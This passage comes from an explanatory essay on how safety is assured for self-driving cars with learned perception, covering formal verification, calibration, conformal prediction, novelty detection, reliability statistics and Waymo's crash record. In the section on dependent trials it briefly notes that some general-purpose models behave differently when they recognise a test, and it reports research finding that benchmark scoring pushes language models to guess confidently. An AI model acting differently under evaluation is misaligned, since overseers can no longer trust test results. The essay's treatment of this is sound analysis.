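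That is the idea behind closed-loop verification, which covers a learned controller together with the machine it controls. If s is the state of the car, such as its speed and distance from an obstacle, π(s) the controller's command, and F the rule that gives the next state, engineers look for a set of states K with two properties:

- no state in K is a collision;
- for every s in K, the next state F(s, π(s)) is also in K.

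A car that starts in K then remains in K at every step, so it never collides. The method reduces a claim about the whole future to one about a single step, which a verifier can check. K might contain all states in which the distance to the obstacle exceeds the stopping distance.

The competition included 12 queries of this kind, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three programs settled all of them, proving six and refuting six. In a related test of whether a controller would keep a simulated drone stable, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 queries and refuted the rest.

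These proofs assume that the controller knows the state. A driverless car has to estimate it from sensors, and if the detector misses a person, the guarantee of a safe distance does not cover that person. One set of queries partly addresses this problem by joining a generator of runway images to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The inputs are then the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers for variations in the scene. The winner settled all 60 queries about whether the steering commands stay close to a simpler model suitable for further analysis. The result again depends on the generator, and it may not carry over to city streets, which are much less orderly than taxiways.

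### Errors in the world model

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If engineers had proved the Cruise taxi safe in a world model that, like its software, ignored collisions between other road users, the proof would have been valid and the taxi would still have run over the woman.

The probability of a failure is at most the probability of a failure while the proof's model holds plus the probability that the model does not hold. If the proof limits the first to 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the street departs from the model in some dangerous way once in a million hours, the total limit is about 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is a thousand times the proven limit, and nearly all of it comes from departures from the model, which the proof does not cover.

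Supporters of the proposal can reply that a world model can specify a range of possibilities instead of an exact prediction. For example, it can assume that a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, and the proof then covers everything in that range. A wider range makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also makes the car more cautious, and a car that allows for every possible movement may hardly be able to pass a crowded pavement. Engineers can also program the car to check its assumptions while it is operating and stop if they no longer hold.

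How convincing this is depends on the application. Physics describes the motion of two aircraft well, and engineers can measure the remaining error. No comparable theory exists for people in a street, or for how they look to a camera. A world model for ACAS Xu is therefore much easier to defend than one for the pedestrian detector.

### Models too large to verify

The National Academies committee judged current verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models and saw no feasible way to scale them to large language models. It cited VGG-16 as a network that posed serious difficulties. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 queries, but some modern designs, such as transformers, are still hard to verify at a tiny fraction of that size.

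One way round the problem is to verify a large model's output instead of the model itself. For example, a large model might propose a path for the car, and a small program could then prove that the path keeps a safe distance from every known obstacle. Runtime monitors, some of which engineers can prove correct, apply the same principle. AI can also help to build verification tools. Developers created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it came second in the competition, with 3,108 settled queries and no penalised errors. With either approach, the car still needs a detector to find the obstacles.

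In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) draw the more radical conclusion that existing methods cannot deliver provable safety for systems with learned components, and that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees. They would measure the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen input, weighting each input by how often the system meets it in use, as Burton and Herd's contract does. Engineers would establish a limit on this probability for each component and work out what these limits imply for the whole system. Unlike local robustness, this measure accounts for snow and people on the ground, but its accuracy depends on how well engineers know how often the car will meet them.

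## Knowing when the output may be wrong

Even a pedestrian detector with a low error rate is sometimes wrong, and the rest of the car can cope better if it receives a warning. Three abilities help, and a system can have one without the others:

- Calibrated confidence means that stated confidence matches actual frequency. Of all the boxes with a score of 90%, nine in ten contain a person.
- Recognition of unfamiliar inputs means raising an alarm when an image is unlike the training data.
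- Abstention means giving no answer when an error is too likely, and leaving the case to a person or to another part of the system.

A pedestrian detector may be well calibrated on ordinary streets and still give a 99% score that an inflatable figure outside a shop is a person, if its data contained nothing similar. An alarm for unfamiliar images does not help when rain blurs a familiar kind of figure. Abstention depends on a score or an alarm, so it can be no more reliable than they are.

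### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input. A figure 100 metres away in fog may fill so few pixels that nobody could tell a person from a post, and a camera cannot see round a corner. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance when the training data contain too few people on crutches. More training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, but reducing aleatoric uncertainty requires a better sensor, more careful labelling or a closer look. The National Academies committee therefore wants developers to estimate the two separately.

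Developers cannot tell from a score of 50% alone which kind of uncertainty produced it. To estimate ignorance, they can train several networks on the same data from different starting values and compare their outputs. In an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, networks trained this way disagreed far more often on unusual images than on ordinary ones. Agreement is weaker evidence of ignorance or its absence than disagreement, because the networks all have the same gaps in their training data.

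### Measuring and repairing calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P( Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the stated confidence. To measure how far a real network is from this ideal, developers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

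ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · | acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ) |

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number, acc(Bₘ) is the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 boxes have an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are right. The other 400 have an average confidence of 70%, and 60% are right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

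Guo and colleagues found that accurate neural networks in 2017 were mostly overconfident. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One likely reason is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

Temperature scaling corrects much of this with a single number. A network produces a raw score zₖ for each label k, and the method divides these scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

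qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the raw scores are 4 for "person" and 0 for "no person", T = 1 gives a 98% probability of a person and T = 2 gives 88%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out images. Changing T does not change which label scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network to 1.26%, and the ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%.

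A low expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough to show that a car's detector is safe. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake once the probability of a person exceeds about 0.1%. Giving a probability of 0.1% when the true figure is 1% is then a serious error, but it hardly affects the ECE. A detector also scores only the boxes it draws, so it can be perfectly calibrated and still miss people entirely.

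### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a classifier that names the object in an image, with 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled images that played no part in training. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label, so that a high score indicates a bad prediction.
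2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, calculate the same score for every possible label, and put each label whose score does not exceed the threshold into the set.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the network assigns an object probabilities of 55% for pedestrian, 30% for cyclist and 15% for post, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the car should allow for both.

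The method guarantees that

P( true label is in the set ) ≥ 90%

provided that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 images is equally probable. The true label's score for the new image is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a poor network, which just produces larger sets. But 99 consecutive frames of one man in a red coat are not exchangeable with an image of the next person the car meets.

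The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new images. With 99 calibration images, the coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With 9,999, the difference is about 0.3 points. Stricter targets also need more data. To guarantee that the set omits the true label no more than once in a million images, developers need at least 999,999 calibration images. With fewer, the set must include every label.

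A more serious limit is that the guarantee holds for images overall, not for each kind of image. Suppose 5% of images are hard and the sets never contain the right label for them. If the sets contain the right label for 95% of the other images, overall coverage is still 0.95 × 95%, or just over 90%. The hard images could all be of people lying on the road. Developers can set a separate threshold for each kind of image, but only for kinds that they have thought of and collected examples of, and that the system can recognise while the car is driving.

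A pedestrian detector must also estimate where people are, and other software must predict where they will go. The National Academies committee reports that engineers calibrate these complex predictions case by case, and it calls for a general method.

### Calibration under distribution shift

According to the committee, calibration needs comparatively little data, but the data must closely match what the system will process in use. Suppose that, among boxes with a score of 90%, a detector is right about 94.4% of those from daytime images and 50% of those from night images. If 90% of these boxes come from daytime images, 90% are right overall, so the detector is perfectly calibrated at that score. If the taxi company then moves to evening work and 80% of the boxes come from night images, only 59% are right, although the score is still 90%. Conformal sets have the same weakness. In the earlier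 example, coverage falls from 90% to 57% if the share of hard cases rises from 5% to 40%.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under distribution shift. Network designs have changed since then, so the comparison is a poor guide to the size of the effect today. Still, checking calibration on familiar data is not enough. D'Amour and colleagues studied eye-disease models whose calibration diverged on images from a new type of camera.

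Engineers can sometimes correct calibration during operation. After predicting a pedestrian's path, a car can observe the actual path within a few seconds and adjust its confidence. It cannot make this adjustment for a person its sensors never detected.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs of a kind absent from the training data. Most methods add a test to a finished network. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, sort them into four families:

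- Output methods look at the network's final scores and raise an alarm if, for example, no label has a high probability.
- Activation and weight methods first trim the network's internal signals or connections, and then calculate a similar score.
- Feature methods measure how far the network's internal description of an image lies from its descriptions of the training images.
- Hybrid methods combine features with final scores.

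A common measure of a detector is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that threshold, the detector also raises false alarms on 5% of familiar images, or one every two seconds on average at ten familiar images a second.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built their test from 655 ImageNet images that people had assigned to one of its 1,000 classes but that belong to none of them. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They then tried 21 detectors on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best combination of detector and network accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. Models that match images with text did worse when they used only the names of the known classes, and every combination in the study accepted at least 51%.

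These images are unusually hard because human checkers had already mistaken each one for a known class, and over half show a close relative of that class. The 64.4% figure is therefore not an estimate for city streets, where confusing two dog breeds does little harm.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs work much better when those inputs look very different from the training data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), a detector called ReAct reached an AUC of about 95% on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, but only about 73% on SSB-hard, whose classes are closer to the familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) reports 99.6% for its own method on one set of unfamiliar images and 80.6% on SSB-hard. A company that quoted only the higher figure would mislead people about how well its detector works.

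Making a network more accurate does not reliably make it easier to detect when its output may be wrong. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined as advanced training methods raised accuracy further. No detector was best for every version, so a car maker that retrains its network has to test its detector again.

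The National Academies committee's explanation is that a network learns only the aspects of images that its training task requires. If upright shape is enough to separate people from everything else in the data, the network may represent a person lying down much as it represents a shadow. A feature method that relies on this representation would not detect anything unusual. Training on more varied data helps, but developers cannot be sure they have included every relevant kind of variation.

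### Why no detector works for every novelty

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of novelty from familiar data alone. Learning here means that, as the training data grow, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible with the rules available to it, whatever the novel inputs are.

Part of the proof concerns novel and familiar images that overlap, so that the same image could belong to either group. Let α be the share of novel images in use. A detector's overall error is

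R(α) = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where R_in is its error on familiar images and R_out its error on novel ones. This is a straight line in α. The training data contain no novel images and give no clue to α, so a single detector has to do well for every value.

Suppose one available rule handles all familiar images correctly, and another flags all novel ones. The lowest possible error is then 0 when α is 0, and approaches 0 as α approaches 1. A detector that matches this minimum at both ends must have R_in = R_out = 0, so it makes no errors at any α in between. No detector can do this if familiar and novel images overlap. For example, if a tenth of each group is indistinguishable from a tenth of the other, and the groups are equally common, every rule gets at least 5% of images wrong, however much familiar data is available.

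Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which covers novel images that never overlap with familiar ones and holds under certain conditions on the available rules. They also identify cases where learning is possible, including when images differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. They conclude that no algorithm should be expected to work in every case. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to the AUC.

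The negative theoretical results on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection may be too pessimistic. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, called non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. Under this definition, several of the negative results become positive. But a developer who does not know which novelties will occur may still not know how much data is enough.

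### The price of abstention

A risk-coverage curve shows how much abstention achieves. Developers rank cases by confidence, withhold answers on the least certain ones, and plot the error rate among the remaining answers against the share of cases answered. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 objects:

| Cases refused | Errors among them | Errors left | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
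| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 1.25% |
| 500 | 48 | 2 | 0.4% |

The first 100 refusals remove 30 errors, but the next 400 remove only 18. The last two errors come with high confidence, so the system would have to refuse more than half of all cases to catch them. With an ideal ranking, refusing 50 cases would remove every error, while refusing 50 at random would leave the error rate at about 5%.

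Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs may be poor at identifying unreliable predictions. *MOOD* (2026) tested such detectors on 264 tasks in which models predict the properties of materials. The detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between abstaining at random and abstaining ideally. This figure may not carry over to cars, because materials data differ greatly from camera images.

A hospital can pass scans that its system refuses to classify to a radiologist and pay for the extra time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second and has no safe default, because even braking can cause a rear-end collision. If it classifies 1,000 objects an hour and refuses 20% of them, it must handle more than three doubtful objects a minute. The committee suggests that the car slow down and approach until its vision system can identify the object. A warning is useless without a response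 of this kind. In Tempe, the software classified the woman as an unknown object several times before it recognised an emergency.

### Why language models guess

Language models often state falsehoods confidently when they could abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces such errors to two stages of training. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

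In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. The share of facts that appear only once in the collection indicates how many others are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The result assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), links this kind of calibration to falsehoods, and notes that later training reduces falsehoods but makes the model less calibrated. However, a program could avoid falsehoods entirely by looking up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replying "I don't know".

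The second stage is meant to make the model more useful and accurate, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing always has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

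They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. An answer with a probability p of being right then has the expected score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p > t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although the paper misprints it as 2. A model that guesses on 100 questions with a 20% chance of success gains 20 points under ordinary scoring. Under the new rule it loses 220, so it does better to abstain.

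The arithmetic is sound, but it does not establish how much of the problem comes from scoring. Kalai and colleagues surveyed benchmarks but did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it made fewer false claims. They also reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This drop fits their account, but other features of the later training could have caused it.

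Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalty for wrong answers on real harm, because harm depends on the application and its users. Safety engineers work on one application at a time and already have to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake, so they are better able to choose the confidence threshold t.

### Use in a safety argument

A safety argument can use calibrated probabilities if developers have measured their calibration in each scenario, including at the low probabilities where the car should already brake. It can also use conformal coverage for each group of people if the calibration images represent the streets where the car will drive. The car can check some limits of its operational design domain without assessing whether an image looks unfamiliar. Satellite positioning can show whether it has left the mapped area, and a clock can show whether it is driving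 outside permitted hours.

Alarms for unfamiliar inputs warrant less trust. Developers can hold back some known novelties, measure how many the alarm catches, and estimate how it would perform on others. The National Academies committee points out that this estimate is reliable only if the known novelties represent future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

Even a correct estimate may not help much. Suppose a car meets a dangerous novelty once in 1,000 hours and its alarm misses 64% of them, about the same share that the best detector for ImageNet-trained networks missed in the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues. The car then meets an undetected one about once in 1,560 hours. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a scene is familiar, and engineers need other evidence that the car can handle novelties nobody listed.

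## Evidence from testing and operation

Developers cannot list every hazard a self-driving car will meet, but they can test it on the road for a long time and count its failures. A long record without failures is evidence that the car can handle even hazards nobody thought of, provided it met them during testing. The rarer failures have to be, the longer the record must be, and for some safety targets it would have to be impossibly long.

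### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of all other trials. A trial can be an hour, a mile or a single use of an emergency system. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the limit on p that such a record supports at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

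The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. A thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is at most about 3 in 1,000. The 95% confidence level means that if p were above this limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the test. The probability that the system meets the limit also depends on what was known before the test, so it need not be 95%.

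A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

The targets for cars are less extreme. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match that rate. The rule of three gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

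The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A company whose cars have killed people can still show that they are safer than human drivers, but it needs a longer record. By RAND's method, showing a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles.

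*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimate of billions of miles relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is sound and affects records with one or two deaths, but not the figure of 275 million miles, which follows from the rule above. In a table in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the RAND method requires 243 million miles after one fatal crash, fewer than after none. An exact calculation gives about 435 million.

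### Butler and Finelli's argument

Engineers knew of the problem long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), wrote about aircraft controls at NASA. They argue as follows:

1. A program responds to its inputs in a fixed way, but its surroundings supply those inputs at random, so it fails at random times. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the system processes K inputs an hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−Ktp).
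2. Life-critical systems must have very low failure probabilities, such as 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The average time to a failure is then 10¹⁰ hours.
3. To measure such a rate by observation, testers must wait for at least one failure. This takes 1.14 million years on average with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000.
4. Finding and repairing faults does not shorten the wait enough.
5. Combining several unreliable programs gives a reliable system only if they rarely fail together, and showing that they rarely do takes as long as testing the whole system.
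6. Statistical testing therefore cannot establish that software meets such a target.

To support the fourth step, they used data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. If it kept falling at the same pace, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of these faults would take 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The extrapolation is generous, because the failure probability may not keep falling at the same pace so far beyond the data.

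Some systems run three programs written by separate teams and act on the majority result. If each program fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A test that finds no joint failures proves little, because two versions could fail together once in 10 million hours and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

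Most of this argument applies to a pedestrian detector, which also processes about ten inputs a second. The repair step may be worse for learned software, because retraining changes the whole network instead of one faulty line. Software may still be this reliable, but the argument shows that no feasible experiment can confirm it.

### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Their first premise concerns an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should expect the system to survive another t hours with probability

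t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours of testing without failure justify even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure. Even odds for a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

The second premise is that an observer can claim more than the testing alone supports only by starting with a strong belief in the system's reliability. In one example, a tester who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants to claim even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing, essentially has to believe that claim before the test begins.

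The third premise is that no available evidence justifies such a strong belief. A development method's good record is not enough. If a method has produced n successful products and no failures, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next product a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Mathematical proof is not enough either, because it applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. A long series of small improvements can build trust in a bridge, but some large programs reach a point where another repair is as likely to do harm as good. Several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than one, but not several orders of magnitude more.

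They conclude that engineers could build a system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and not know it until the system had run for a very long time. Better statistical methods would not make up for the missing evidence.

The first two premises are mathematical, but the third is a survey of the methods available in 1993, so a new source of strong evidence could overturn it. Proofs now provide such evidence for some small learned controllers. Developers of perception software, however, lack even the written specification that programmers in 1993 could check their software against.

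Critical aircraft systems can need failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even at that rate, across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, there is about a one in ten chance that a given system will fail catastrophically, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be so reliable. Under British guidance for nuclear plants at the time, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability they needed.

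### Larger fleets

In an online discussion in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called RAND's estimates silly because they assumed only 100 cars. He proposed 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year. At 25 mph they would cover 625 million miles a year and reach 275 million in less than six months.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it to operate on a large scale, whereas Jones's fleet would show whether a car already in mass use had been safe enough. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. They can see that most airliner types have had few accidents, but they must decide in advance whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

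A large fleet produces evidence quickly, but the people around it bear the risk meanwhile. An operator can limit that risk by starting with a few cars and adding more as the record grows. Even then, 100,000 cars on Jones's schedule would need 120 years to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### Trials that are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, but successive images of the same pedestrian are not. Larger units such as miles have the same problem if a fleet drives most of them on the same dry streets.

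Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which λ is the chance that a failure directly follows another failure. The probability of n trials without a failure is then

(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

When p is small and λ is not too close to 1, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 / ((1 − λ)n). If λ is 0.9, testers need ten times as many trials to reach the same limit as they would if λ were 0. If λ is 1, the system either passes every trial or fails every one, so successes after the first add no evidence.

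A very long record without failures can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in a system. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao find that this happens when the assessor starts with too little confidence. Even an endless run of successes could come from a mediocre system whose tests all resemble each other, rather than from a good system. In some of their scenarios, a few failures would have given the assessor more confidence than none.

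The tests must also resemble real use, which is harder to arrange for general-purpose models, since some behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Companies know something about a car before they put it on the road. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to account for this knowledge without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify that much detail. The conservative method requires only one or two statements, then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

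Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road test, that their car's death rate is at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, one hundredth of the human rate h. They have no further opinion about the other 10%. For a record without deaths, the least favourable assumption is that the car's rate is exactly ε with probability 90% and just above h with probability 10%. This is because, among cars less safe than a human driver, those with a rate just above h are the hardest to detect.

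After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

0.9 · e^(−εn) / ( 0.9 · e^(−εn) + 0.1 · e^(−hn) )

This reaches 95% confidence at 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence in ε, they need 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

The calculation is correct, but most of the assurance comes from the initial belief. The engineers began with 10% doubt, and the driving only has to reduce it to 5%. A car slightly worse than a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so the road test alone does little to rule out such a car. By the 3/n rule, the same record shows with 95% confidence only that the car's death rate is below about four times the human rate.

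The 90% figure therefore needs strong support of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple, conventionally verified safety system that stops the car when the learned software fails. This is plausible for a system that checks the car's speed or its distance from a known obstacle, but much less so for failures that begin with an undetected pedestrian, because the safety system has to detect the pedestrian too.

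The method also cannot justify claiming a rate below ε, however many miles are driven without a failure, because the engineers' stated belief gives no grounds for such a claim. Failures sharply increase the mileage it requires. After one death, showing a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who starts out considering every rate equally likely.

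### Evidence after an update

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but developers often update driving software, and each time they need to justify applying the old version's record to the new one.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how strong this argument must be. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. Given the 90% belief, this is just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The engineers then release version B.

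| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B needs without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, because the engineers had direct grounds for believing in A, such as its verified safety system, but believe in B only because it resembles A. They could do better by collecting the same kind of direct evidence for B.

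D'Amour and colleagues trained equally accurate copies of a network that differed so much on unusual images that even 99% confidence in a retrained network is a lot to ask. A developer who retrains a detector to recognise people on scooters might make it worse at recognising wheelchairs, and a good test score would not rule this out. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad repair to any software can do unlimited harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Regulators have their own rules on which updates need fresh approval.

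Some developers instead point out that test drivers take over from the software less often as the miles add up, and a company can extrapolate this trend to forecast future takeovers. Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for claims about safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may also take over less often when they should.

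### Simulated miles

Simulation seems to make far more testing possible, because a computer can simulate billions of miles of driving without endangering anyone. By 2020 Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a project at Google, had driven 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

Engineers use simulation to avoid driving billions of real test miles. If 10 billion simulated miles pass without a death, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, but only for the simulator. As with the world model in a proof, engineers must add the rate of fatal situations that the simulator gets wrong. Suppose it omits a kind of event that kills someone once in 100 million miles, such as another car throwing a pedestrian into the taxi's path. This adds 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, more than 30 times the simulated bound, and further simulation does not reduce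 it. To show that the added rate is below 10⁻⁹ using only driving without a death, engineers would need 3 billion real miles.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving their absence. If a simulated car hits a child who runs out from behind a bus, engineers can reproduce the scene on a test track and correct the fault, even if the simulator is inaccurate in many other ways. After each update, they can rerun every scene that has caused trouble before. They can also simulate known dangers far more often than they occur on the road, then weight the results by how often each one occurs there. This gives a failure rate for the known dangers, if the simulated sensors and people behave realistically enough. Engineers can check this realism by reproducing recorded drives in the simulator and comparing the simulated car's responses with the real car's.

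Running the software faster than real time shortens testing, but somebody still has to determine whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could reach their target after 1.3 years of accelerated testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A company can run its detector on a billion recorded images in days, but it also needs a reliable label for each image to check the results.

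### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles to allow comparisons with human drivers, at least for the more common kinds of crash. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published such a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with no one behind the wheel through January 2025. The crash reports come from a federal database, and Waymo supplied the mileage. The human benchmark uses crash rates for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities.

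Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in three categories: those with any reported injury, those in which an airbag inflated, and those with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was at junctions, where the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. The cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types of crash. Waymo later extended the comparison on its website to 96 million miles, up to June 2025, and reported 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse.

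This is much stronger evidence than a test-set score because it covers the whole car in real traffic, including hazards nobody listed. The company chose where and when its cars drove, so the result depends on how well the researchers matched the human benchmark to those conditions. A moderate matching error could not explain a difference of 96%, but it could matter for smaller differences. The company's employees did the analysis, although outsiders can check the crash reports.

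Waymo's record supports only weak claims about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, about one death would be expected in 96 million miles, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 35% chance of having none. Even a record of no deaths over that distance could rule out only death rates above about three times the human rate. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, though not necessarily at fault. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another vehicle died.

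Crash rates do not reveal every hazard. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software could drive them into gates and chains. In autumn 2025 American regulators began to investigate why its taxis were driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December to change their software. It knew of no injuries from the school bus incidents, so they did not appear in its injury figures. A school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more cases after Waymo had told it that an update was in place.

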